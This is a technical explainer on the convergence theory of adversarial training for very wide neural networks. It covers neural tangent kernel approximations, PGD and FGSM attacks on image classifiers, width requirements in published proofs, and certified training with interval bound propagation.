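# Adversarial training of very wide neural networks, analysed by linear approximation

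## Adversarial training, wide networks and the tangent kernel

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's answer. In ordinary training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, measures the error of the output with a loss function, and changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the loss. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters the example, within a fixed limit, to increase the loss as far as it can, and the network then trains on the altered version.

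Adversarial training is simple to run but hard to analyse, because the loss depends on the weights and the input in a complicated way, and the attack changes every time the weights do. One line of theory avoids part of this difficulty by studying very wide networks, which have a great many units in each layer. Under the usual scaling, each weight in such a network barely changes during training. A function that is linear in the weights can then approximate the network, and a formula involving one matrix describes the whole course of training. This holds for ordinary training, but it is a separate question whether it still holds when an attacker picks the inputs, and whether the networks people use are close enough to the infinite-width limit.

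### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that the GoogLeNet image classifier gave a photograph by shifting its pixels by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.25 per pixel raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training the same kind of network with random noise of that size hardly helped (86.2% and 90.4% error for two kinds of noise), but training it on adversarial examples cut the error to 17.9%.

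A norm measures how much the attacker changes an input. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The perturbation radius ρ is the largest distance, in a stated norm, that the attacker may move an input. Experiments on images mostly use ℓ∞, while theory papers on wide networks more often use ℓ2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of the method into one formula. For N training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, a loss ℓ and a network f with weights W, it reads

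$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f(x_i';W),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer minimises the resulting average, called the robust loss. If the robust loss is close to zero, the loss on the training examples stays small under any perturbation within ρ, including those from attacks that haven't been invented yet.

For a realistic network nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks around each input. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within ρ of the original and repeats the step

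$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\rho}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell\big(f(x^k;W),y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each coordinate to raise the loss, α is the step size, and $\Pi_\rho$ projects the result back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ limit, this projection clips each coordinate to within ρ of its original value. The trainer then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the attacked point as data.

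On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, in seven steps of size 2. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, still describe that setting as common. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. To check that PGD came close to finding the true maximum loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses were tightly clustered, even though the end points were far apart. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse perturbations, but it cannot exclude isolated peaks in the loss that those methods miss.

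The effect of width appeared early, in the same experiments. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes collapsed to predicting a single class for every input, and the robust loss fell as the networks grew.

### How training turns into a kernel equation

Leave the attacker out for the moment. Write X for the N training inputs, y for the vector of labels, and $f_t(X)$ for the vector of the network's N outputs at training time t. Take the squared loss $\tfrac12\|f(X)-y\|^2$ and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move as

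$$\dot W_t=-\nabla_W f_t(X)^{\top}\big(f_t(X)-y\big),$$

and by the chain rule the output at any input x, in the training set or not, moves as

$$\dot f_t(x)=-\Theta_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-y\big),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_W f_t(x),\,\nabla_W f_t(x')\big\rangle.$$

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Under the NTK, two inputs are similar if the same small change to the weights shifts both outputs, so correcting an error at x′ also changes the output at x by an amount proportional to Θ(x, x′).

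So far the equation is exact at any width. It is also unsolvable in general, since the kernel itself changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications disappear in the limit of infinite width. The kernel at initialisation, which depends on the random starting weights in any finite network, settles to a fixed function of the depth, the activation function and the variance of those weights. It then stays there throughout training. With Θ constant, the errors on the training set decay as $f_t(X)-y=e^{-\Theta t}(f_0(X)-y)$, where Θ without arguments means the N × N matrix Θ(X, X). Putting this back into the equation for $\dot f_t(x)$ and integrating from 0 to t gives

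$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The weights no longer appear in the formula. If we split the initial error into components along the eigenvectors of Θ, each component shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The network fits patterns that are simple under the kernel (those with large eigenvalues) early, and the rest take much longer. Jacot and colleagues gave this as a reason to stop training early. As t goes to infinity, the formula becomes kernel regression, a classical method, with the random initial function $f_0$ as an offset. The inverse requires every eigenvalue of Θ to be positive. Jacot and colleagues proved this for distinct inputs of length 1 and any non-polynomial activation function, provided the network has at least one hidden layer.

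Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, told the same story from the side of the weights. Their linearised network is the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights $W_0$:

$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}(x;W)=f(x;W_0)+\nabla_W f(x;W_0)\cdot(W-W_0).$$

The gradient of $f^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is frozen, so its kernel stays constant and the closed form above, with the kernel computed at initialisation, describes it exactly at any width. Lee and colleagues proved that the real network stays within order $1/\sqrt{m}$ of $f^{\mathrm{lin}}$ throughout training, where $m$ is the width. The proof needs the squared loss, a learning rate below a threshold, and inputs of length at most 1. They state the bound for one input at a time. An attacker chooses the input after seeing the weights, so adversarial training needs a stronger approximation that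 holds over the entire perturbation set at once.

### Why a wider network moves each weight less

A two-layer network is enough to see the mechanism. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where σ is the ReLU activation (it passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), each $a_j$ is a fixed random sign, and each weight vector $w_j$ starts as a draw from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. The sum has m terms of random sign, so its typical size is $\sqrt m$, and the prefactor brings the output back to order 1.

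That prefactor also appears in the gradient. For an input of length 1, the gradient with respect to a single $w_j$ has length at most $1/\sqrt m$. Du and colleagues added up the motion over all of training and found that no neuron travels further than

$$\|w_j(t)-w_j(0)\|\le\frac{\sqrt N\,\|y-f_0(X)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. The starting length of $w_j$ is about $\sqrt d$ whatever the width. Make the network four times wider and the bound on relative movement halves. The output can still change as much as the labels require, because m neurons each contribute a change of order $1/\sqrt m$ times the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$, and the total is of order 1.

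Because the weights move little, the kernel also changes little. In this network Θ(x, x′) equals x · x′ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs, so it changes only when some neuron switches on or off. A neuron whose weights have moved a distance s can switch on a given input only if $w_j(0)\cdot x$ began within s of zero. Since $w_j(0)\cdot x$ is Gaussian, the probability of this is at most about 0.8s. Since s shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, the change in the kernel does too.

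The bound on movement assumes a stable kernel, and the stability of the kernel assumes little movement. Du and colleagues resolved this circularity by showing that, for large enough m, neither condition can be the first to fail. Their theorem requires m of order $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $N^6$ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A network that wide could never be built, but Du and colleagues had used only the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper tools to lower the required width.

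Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ steps, at a range of widths $m$. The relative change in the first and last layers fell as $1/\sqrt m$ and in the middle layers as $1/m$. The kernel's relative change fell at close to $1/m$, faster than the theorem guarantees. They noted that the gap between the network and its linearisation grows with dataset size, so a width that suffices for 128 images may not suffice for 50,000.

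### The kernel regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training, also called the kernel regime. They attributed it more to the scale of the model's output than to its width. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, and almost any smooth model is approximately linear over such a small change.

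In a two-layer network the prefactor sets the scale. With a general prefactor α(m), Chizat and colleagues showed that the departure from linearity depends on a quantity of order

$$m^{-1/2}+\frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

For $\alpha(m) = 1/\sqrt{m}$, both terms vanish as $m$ grows. For $\alpha(m) = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1, so neurons still move substantially however many there are, and the network changes its internal representation of the data, which is known as feature learning. "Wide" in this literature therefore means wide under the $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, because an infinitely wide network with the $1/m$ prefactor is not in the kernel regime.

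Researchers disagreed from the start about how well the regime describes practical networks. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10 and compared it with its linearised version. The two sets of accuracy curves agreed closely. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard image networks by factors of 7 and 8 and got test accuracies of 91.0% and 89.7% from ordinary training, but 56.7% and 61.7% from the lazy versions.

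The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues used small learning rates, the squared loss and a slightly altered architecture, and under these conditions the real network stays near the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues compared a well-tuned ordinary network with a lazy copy of it. Their lazy copies reached only 55% and 61% accuracy even on the training images, so part of the shortfall came from failing to fit the data, because the linearised problem was badly conditioned. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. They concluded that wide networks can be lazy but that the ones which perform well are far from that limit, and Lee and colleagues' experiments do not contradict this.

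### Notation and units

Papers in this area reuse one another's letters for different things, so it helps to fix them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| m | width: units in each hidden layer | n in Lee and colleagues |
| N | number of training examples | n in Du and colleagues |
| d | number of input coordinates | n₀ in Jacot and colleagues |
| ρ | perturbation radius, with its norm | ε in Mądry and colleagues, whose ρ is the robust loss |
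| β | mixing weight: share of the objective on adversarial loss, with 1 − β on clean loss | a scale for bias terms in Jacot and colleagues |
| R | ball size: how far the weights may travel from initialisation in a proof | |

The min-max objective has β = 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues used an even split. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, scale the ball size R in two ways. For a deep network, they keep each layer within $R/\sqrt m$ of its initial weights. For a two-layer network with an explicit factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in front, they keep the whole weight matrix within R of its initial value. The second scaling fits the calculation above, because m neurons that each move by order $1/\sqrt m$ give a total Euclidean movement of order 1.

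Radii need more care. Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both require the clean and attacked inputs to have length exactly 1. Wu and colleagues correctly remark that one can always rescale the data to satisfy this, but rescaling an image also rescales the attacker's budget.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. If an attack can move each value by up to 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most 0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, and it comes close to this when the attack moves nearly every value to its limit. If the colour values, on a 0–1 scale, have a mean near 0.47 and a standard deviation near 0.25, their root mean square is about 0.53 and the image's length is about 0.53 × √3,072 ≈ 29.5. The radius to compare with a theorem about unit-length inputs is therefore roughly 1.74/29.5 ≈ 0.06.

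The estimate depends on preprocessing. Subtracting the mean from each colour value roughly halves the image's length, to about 13.9, so the same budget becomes about 0.125 of that length. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards scales the image and the budget equally, so the ratio doesn't change. The estimate depends even more on the dataset. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, while a typical digit image has a length of about 9.

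The conversion also works in only one direction, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget and many outside it, such as switching three colour values from fully dark to fully bright. A theorem about the whole ℓ2 ball therefore covers more perturbations than the experiments test, and its conditions may be harder to meet as a result.

### Linear in the weights, linear in the input

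"Nearly linear" has two easily confused meanings in this literature, linearity in the weights W and linearity in the input x. The kernel results concern the weights. For a fixed input, the output of a wide network follows $f^{\mathrm{lin}}$ as W varies. Both Lee and colleagues and Chizat and colleagues point out that $f^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is generally not linear in x, since the gradient $\nabla_W f(x;W_0)$ can depend on x in any nonlinear way the architecture allows.

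One-step attacks hold the weights fixed and treat the loss as linear in the input, so moving the input by δ gives a loss of about $\ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$. If no coordinate of δ may exceed ρ in size, this approximation is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ρ in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear in x before the final sigmoid, but it may not for a deep network.

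A two-layer network at initialisation shows the difference between linearity in the weights and linearity in the input. The linearisation in the weights is exact because no weight has moved yet. But if two inputs of length 1 are 0.06 apart, a neuron with Gaussian weights is on for one and off for the other with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, or about 2%. Each neuron that switches puts a kink in the function between the two points. This probability doesn't depend on the network's width. A wider network has more kinks, but they are smaller, so the overall change in the input gradient stays about the same.

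Trained networks have such kinks too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared images with their FGSM versions and found that they lay in different linear regions, the patches of input space on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The FGSM direction crossed significantly more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. The attack can still work despite these crossings, since many small kinks can leave the loss almost straight. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD at small radii, but that networks trained on FGSM examples at larger radii had no resistance to PGD.

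*SORA* (2026) describes an abrupt form of this failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the data) of one-step training while accuracy under FGSM climbs. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), networks trained from scratch can have this problem at a radius as small as 7 on the 0–255 scale. Networks that start from pretrained weights tolerate larger radii, but at a radius of 16, those fine-tuned with FGSM were 10.0 percentage points less robust than those fine-tuned with PGD.

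*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports that FGSM training never collapsed at any radius tested when only the final layer was trained, with the rest of the network frozen. Such a model is exactly linear in its trained weights but still non-linear in its input. One plausible explanation is that collapse requires features that training can change, in which case a network deep in the kernel regime might also avoid it. Even then, avoiding collapse would not mean that FGSM finds the worst perturbation.

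Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, reason that because a wide network is nearly linear in its weights, it can also be treated as nearly linear in slightly perturbed inputs. They therefore replace the input gradient during the attack with its value at the clean input before training. Near-linearity in the weights does not imply near-linearity in the inputs, so this step is an extra assumption, and their conclusions about the linearised network depend on it. Gao and colleagues do not need this assumption. They let the attack be any rule that returns a point in the perturbation set, even one that jumps discontinuously as the weights change, and use only the fact that the network is close to linear in its weights when the attacked input is held fixed.

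## Why training converges although the attack keeps changing

Du and colleagues' convergence proof for ordinary training relies on $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, staying above zero for a fixed list of N inputs. In adversarial training the list changes at every step. Write $A(W,x)$ for the point that the attack returns when the network has weights W and the clean input is x. Training then works on

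$$L_A(W)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(A(W,x_i);W),\,y_i\big),$$

which Gao and colleagues call the surrogate loss. It never exceeds the robust loss, written $L_*(W)$, and equals it only if the attack finds a worst allowed point for every example.

The weights appear twice in this formula, once in the network and once in the attack. A tiny change in W may lead PGD to a different local maximum, on the far side of the perturbation set, and make $L_A$ jump. A proof that relies on the loss changing smoothly doesn't cover such jumps. Including every possible attacked point in the kernel matrix doesn't help either, because nearly identical inputs have nearly identical rows, which push $\lambda_0$ towards zero.

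Mądry and colleagues justified their method with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum. They reasoned that the gradient at a worst-case input gives a direction in which the robust loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. To see how this can happen, suppose two attacked versions of an image have the same loss, and their weight gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ partly oppose each other, so that $g_1\cdot g_2<0$. A small step of size α against $g_1$ lowers the first loss by about $\alpha\|g_1\|^2$ but raises the second by about $\alpha|g_1\cdot g_2|$. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it goes up.

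*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence on the condition that each attacked point is close to a maximum of the loss within the perturbation set. Closeness is measured by how much the loss could still rise, to first order, within that set. Gao and colleagues put no such condition on the attack, and they do not claim in their proof that the loss falls at every step.

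### An opponent who picks a loss at every step

The argument comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against an opponent. In each round, the learner chooses weights $W_t$, the opponent then picks a loss function $L_t$, and the learner incurs the loss $L_t(W_t)$. If every $L_t$ is convex, the average loss of gradient descent with small steps is at most slightly higher than any fixed weights would have incurred on the same loss functions. Researchers call this difference the regret.

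The opponent here sees $W_t$ before choosing a loss, and not every online algorithm keeps its regret guarantee against such an opponent. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) warns that some applications of online learning to adversarial training lack the regret guarantee claimed for them. Its motivating case is an opponent who optimises against the learner's current output. Gradient descent keeps its guarantee in this setting because its regret bound comes from an inequality that holds at each step for whatever loss the opponent picks.

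In adversarial training, the attack supplies the loss. At step t it returns the points $x_i^t=A(W_t,x_i)$, and the loss for that round is

$$L_t(W)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i^t;W),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacked points now stay fixed while W varies. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training algorithm does the same, computing the weight gradient as if the attacked data did not depend on the weights.

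A network isn't linear in its weights, so $L_t$ isn't convex, but near initialisation it comes close. Take a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and the usual prefactor of $1/\sqrt m$. For a fixed input of length 1, the weight gradient of f changes by at most order $1/\sqrt m$ times the distance the weights move. If ℓ is convex in the output and has a bounded slope, then for any other weights $W^*$

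$$L_t(W^*)\ \ge\ L_t(W_t)+\big\langle\nabla L_t(W_t),\,W^*-W_t\big\rangle-\frac{c}{\sqrt m}\,\|W^*-W_t\|^2 .$$

Except for the last term, this is the ordinary inequality for a convex function. The constant c is the same for every input on the unit sphere, so the inequality holds for any input the attack produces.

Now choose $W^*$ to be the network with the lowest robust loss in the initialisation ball, the set of weights within distance R of the starting weights. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $W_t$ to $W^*$. The training step is $W_{t+1}=W_t-\alpha\nabla L_t(W_t)$, and expanding the square gives

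$$d_{t+1}^2=d_t^2-2\alpha\big\langle\nabla L_t(W_t),\,W_t-W^*\big\rangle+\alpha^2\|\nabla L_t(W_t)\|^2 .$$

The near-convexity inequality bounds the middle term, and the gradient has length of order 1, so

$$d_{t+1}^2\ \le\ d_t^2-2\alpha\big[L_t(W_t)-L_t(W^*)\big]+\frac{2c\alpha}{\sqrt m}\,d_t^2+O(\alpha^2).$$

The first loss in the bracket, $L_t(W_t)$, is the surrogate loss $L_A(W_t)$. The second, $L_t(W^*)$, is the loss of the comparison network $W^*$ on points that the attack generated against $W_t$. Those points lie in the allowed perturbation sets, so $L_t(W^*)\le L_*(W^*)$, where $L_*(W^*)$ is the worst-case loss of $W^*$ over those sets. The bound $L_*(W^*)$ is the same at every step, whatever points the attack returns.

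As long as the surrogate loss exceeds $L_*(W^*)$ by more than the error terms, each step therefore brings the weights closer to $W^*$. The robust loss may rise along the way, as it does in the tie between two attacks, but the distance still falls. It cannot fall below zero, so the surrogate loss cannot stay high for ever. When we add up the inequality over T steps, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, which leaves

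$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_A(W_t)-L_*(W^*)\ \le\ \frac{d_0^2}{2\alpha T}+O(\alpha)+O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

provided the weights stay within a few multiples of R from where they started. To make the right-hand side about ε, take a step size of order ε, a number of steps of order $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$. This is the width in Gao and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks, which concludes that

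$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(W_t)\ \le\ L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon .$$

The algorithm does not force the weights to stay near their starting point, but the same inequality limits how far they can move before the conclusion holds. $W^*$ lies within R of the starting point, so if the weights ever get more than 3R from the start, they are more than 2R from $W^*$, and their distance to $W^*$ has at least doubled. With the chosen step size and width, the distance can grow that much only if the surrogate loss came within ε of $L_*(W^*)$ at some earlier step, in which case the conclusion already holds.

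The argument depends on the learner taking small steps. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may never settle if the classifier and the attacker take turns switching outright to their best response. This can happen even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the near-convexity inequality has no error term, so the full-sized jumps prevent convergence, not a lack of width.

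### Deep ReLU networks and the required width

Gao and colleagues' other theorem covers ReLU networks with H trained layers. It uses projected gradient descent, which after each step moves the weights back to the nearest point at which every layer is within $R/\sqrt m$ of its initial value. If the width is at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7$ and $d^2$, then with high probability over the random starting weights, the same conclusion holds after on the order of $R^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

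The ReLU makes the proof harder because the weight gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Near-linearity then holds only with high probability for each input, and the attacker can choose from infinitely many inputs. Gao and colleagues cover the unit sphere with a fine grid and treat small changes of input around each grid point as changes of weights. Replacing a grid point x with a nearby input at distance s affects all later layers in the same way as changing the first trained matrix by an amount of order s. Known results about changes of weights then also apply to changes of input.

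The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, but the probability of failure at each point shrinks exponentially with roughly $(mR)^{2/3}H$. A width somewhat above $d^{3/2}$ is enough to make failure unlikely across the whole grid, and a width of $d^2$ leaves some margin.

The high powers in the required width come from the approximation error, which is of order $R^2/\sqrt m$ for the smooth two-layer network but $m^{-1/6}R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}$ for the deep ReLU network. To bring the deep network's error below ε, the width must grow like $1/\varepsilon^6$. The proof needs a width of only about $R^8H^{15}(\log m)^3/\varepsilon^6$, and the theorem raises each power by one to absorb the logarithms.

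Zhang and colleagues proved a version for two-layer ReLU networks without the projection. They bound how far each neuron can move by adding up the lengths of its steps, which gives order $R^2/(\varepsilon m^{2/3})$. Their approximation requires this distance to be at most $m^{-15/24}$. Since 2/3 is 16/24, the two powers of $m$ differ by only 1/24, so the width must be at least of order $(R^2/\varepsilon)^{24}$.

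The table compares the three results for R = 10 and a target gap of ε = 0.1, ignoring all constants. In each result, R limits how far the output can move from its initial value, so using the same R makes the comparison fair.

| | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Gao and colleagues, deep, H = 3 | Zhang and colleagues, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | smooth | ReLU | ReLU |
| Projection | no | yes | no |
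| Width, order of | R⁴/ε² | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least d² | largest of N⁸, (RN/ε)^(24/11) and (R²/ε)²⁴ |
| Width for R = 10, ε = 0.1 | 10⁶ | 4 × 10²³ | 10⁷² (with N = 50,000) |
| Steps | 10⁴ | 9 × 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

A two-layer network with a million hidden units and CIFAR-10 inputs has about three billion weights, which is large but possible to build. The other two networks are too large to build. For the deep network, the condition $m\ge d^2$ requires a width of only about 9.4 million, so it doesn't affect the overall requirement. Going from three layers to six multiplies the required width by 65,536, and Gao and colleagues concede that depth can only worsen their bound. In practice, networks of ordinary size reach low loss under the attack they train on, so these figures mostly reflect how loose the proofs' bounds are.

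R = 10 is also only an illustration. Neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas contains the number of examples N or the perturbation radius ρ, but both affect the result through R. A larger ball contains better comparison networks, so $L_*(W^*)$ falls as R grows, while the required width rises as the fourth or ninth power of R. A ball of moderate size may contain no network with robust loss near zero, in which case the theorems guarantee only that training does about as well as a poor comparison network.

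Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, obtained a stronger result for a different kind of opponent. Both players are wide two-layer networks that alternately take gradient steps. The loss must be strongly convex in the minimising player's output and strongly concave in the other's. At a width of order $N^3/d$, leaving out logarithms and constants of the loss, play reaches a point from which the two players together could gain at most ε by changing their weights. For CIFAR-10 this width is about 4 × 10¹⁰ units. An attacker who changes pixels within a ball doesn't generally face a concave problem, so this result does not replace the regret argument.

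### What the theorems guarantee

Gao and colleagues bound the surrogate loss at the best training step, not the last one. This is a mild restriction, since training computes the surrogate loss anyway and one can keep the weights from the step where it was lowest. Zhang and colleagues bound the average over all steps, which is a little stronger. For example, if a non-negative loss averages at most 0.1, it can exceed 0.2 on at most half of the steps.

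Neither form of the result rules out cycling. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that in practical adversarial training the loss may never converge, because interactions between examples in different batches can make gradient descent cycle. The theorems don't address batches, since they assume that every step uses the whole training set. Gao and colleagues' conclusion would also still hold if the loss reached a low point and then rose again.

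The bound also applies only to the attack used in training. These theorems define an attack broadly enough to include $A(W,x)=x$, which leaves every input unchanged. With that attack, the theorem still holds but bounds only the clean loss. Training on FGSM examples guarantees low loss only on FGSM examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting. If the training attack is PGD, PGD with the same settings will fail against the best network on most training examples once the bound is small enough, but a stronger attack may still succeed.

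A weak attack gives a weak guarantee because it leaves a large gap between $L_A$ and $L_*$. If the attack's loss at the best step, averaged over the examples, is within τ of the highest possible, the robust loss there is at most $L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon+\tau$. Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that τ is often small for PGD. But nobody can bound τ for a general network, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, as *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) points out.

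Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved that the PGD attack converges for two-layer networks when the attacker maximises a lower bound on the classification error instead of the training loss. Their analysis of the full training process holds at any width and from any initialisation, so it does not depend on the kernel regime. However, it assumes that the data are linearly separable, which is a much stronger assumption than any Gao and colleagues make.

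Finally, $L_A$ averages only over the training examples, so a low surrogate loss does not guarantee a low loss on new images. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity appears to help robust training much more than robust generalisation. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), fitting the training data exactly in the kernel regime can even make the adversarial error on new data grow without limit.

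### Certified training with interval bounds

Certified training accounts for perturbations that an attack might miss. Instead of running an attack, it computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set at each step and trains the network to lower that bound. If the bound is small enough, no attack within the radius can succeed on the training data.

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take and passes these intervals on to the next layer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analysed it for the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with labels of ±1, the logistic loss and gradient flow. If an attacker may move each coordinate of x by up to ρ, then $w_r\cdot x$ can change by up to $\rho\|w_r\|_1$,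 where $\|w_r\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Let the margin be $y_if(x_i)$, which is positive when the network classifies example i correctly. Its lower bound is

$$\underline u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big[\sum_{r:\,y_ia_r=1}\sigma\big(w_r\cdot x_i-\rho\|w_r\|_1\big)-\sum_{r:\,y_ia_r=-1}\sigma\big(w_r\cdot x_i+\rho\|w_r\|_1\big)\Big].$$

Training minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-\underline u_i})$. Once this sum is below $\log 2$, every $\underline u_i$ is positive, so the network provably classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation.

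The bound is pessimistic because it picks the worst perturbation separately for each neuron. It uses the lowest value of every neuron that raises the correct label's score and the highest value of every neuron that lowers it, although usually no single input could produce all these values at once. Gao and colleagues remarked that their analysis extends to certified training. Wang and colleagues disagreed, arguing that earlier proofs evaluate the network at an actual attacked input, while interval bounds don't correspond to any such input.

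The proof uses Du and colleagues' method, which applies again because the bound is an explicit function of the weights and no attack algorithm can make it jump. A kernel matrix built from the gradients of the $\underline u_i$ governs training. Its smallest eigenvalue at infinite width, again written $\lambda_0$, is positive if no two training inputs can become parallel under allowed perturbations. The loss falls exponentially while all neurons stay near their starting weights.

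The convergence proof requires training to reach zero error before the neurons leave the region where the proof works. In Wang and colleagues' bound, a neuron moves at a speed of at most $N/\sqrt m$, so it takes a time of order $\sqrt m$ to leave that region. The time training needs is proportional to the initial loss. In ordinary training, the initial loss doesn't depend on the width, so a wide enough network always reaches zero error in time. With interval bounds, the initial loss contains a term of order $Nd\rho\sqrt m/\delta$, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a real input, the random signs $a_r$ make the neurons' contributions largely cancel, but the interval bound shifts all of them in the harmful direction, and m shifts of order $\rho d/\sqrt m$ add up to $\rho d\sqrt m$.

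The time available and the time needed therefore both grow like $\sqrt m$, and extra width helps only if the radius is below a fixed limit. Solving Wang and colleagues' inequality gives

$$\rho\ \lesssim\ \frac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{5/2}N^4},\qquad \sqrt m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{d^{3/2}N^4}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2-C\rho\,d^{5/2}N^4}$$

for some constant C. (Their theorem prints $N^3$ in the limit on ρ, but the derivation gives $N^4$.) The required width becomes infinite as ρ approaches the limit. For 10,000 MNIST images, with d = 784 and $\delta\lambda_0$ set to 1, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. Gao and colleagues' convergence theorems have no such limit on ρ, since a larger radius only worsens the comparison loss.

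This condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but widening the network did fail to help in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks for 70 epochs to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At ρ = 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, the certified error on the training set stayed far from zero even at a width of 80,000, the most their graphics card could hold. At larger radii the error stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect that $\lambda_0$ becomes very small when perturbations are large, in which case extra width would not help.

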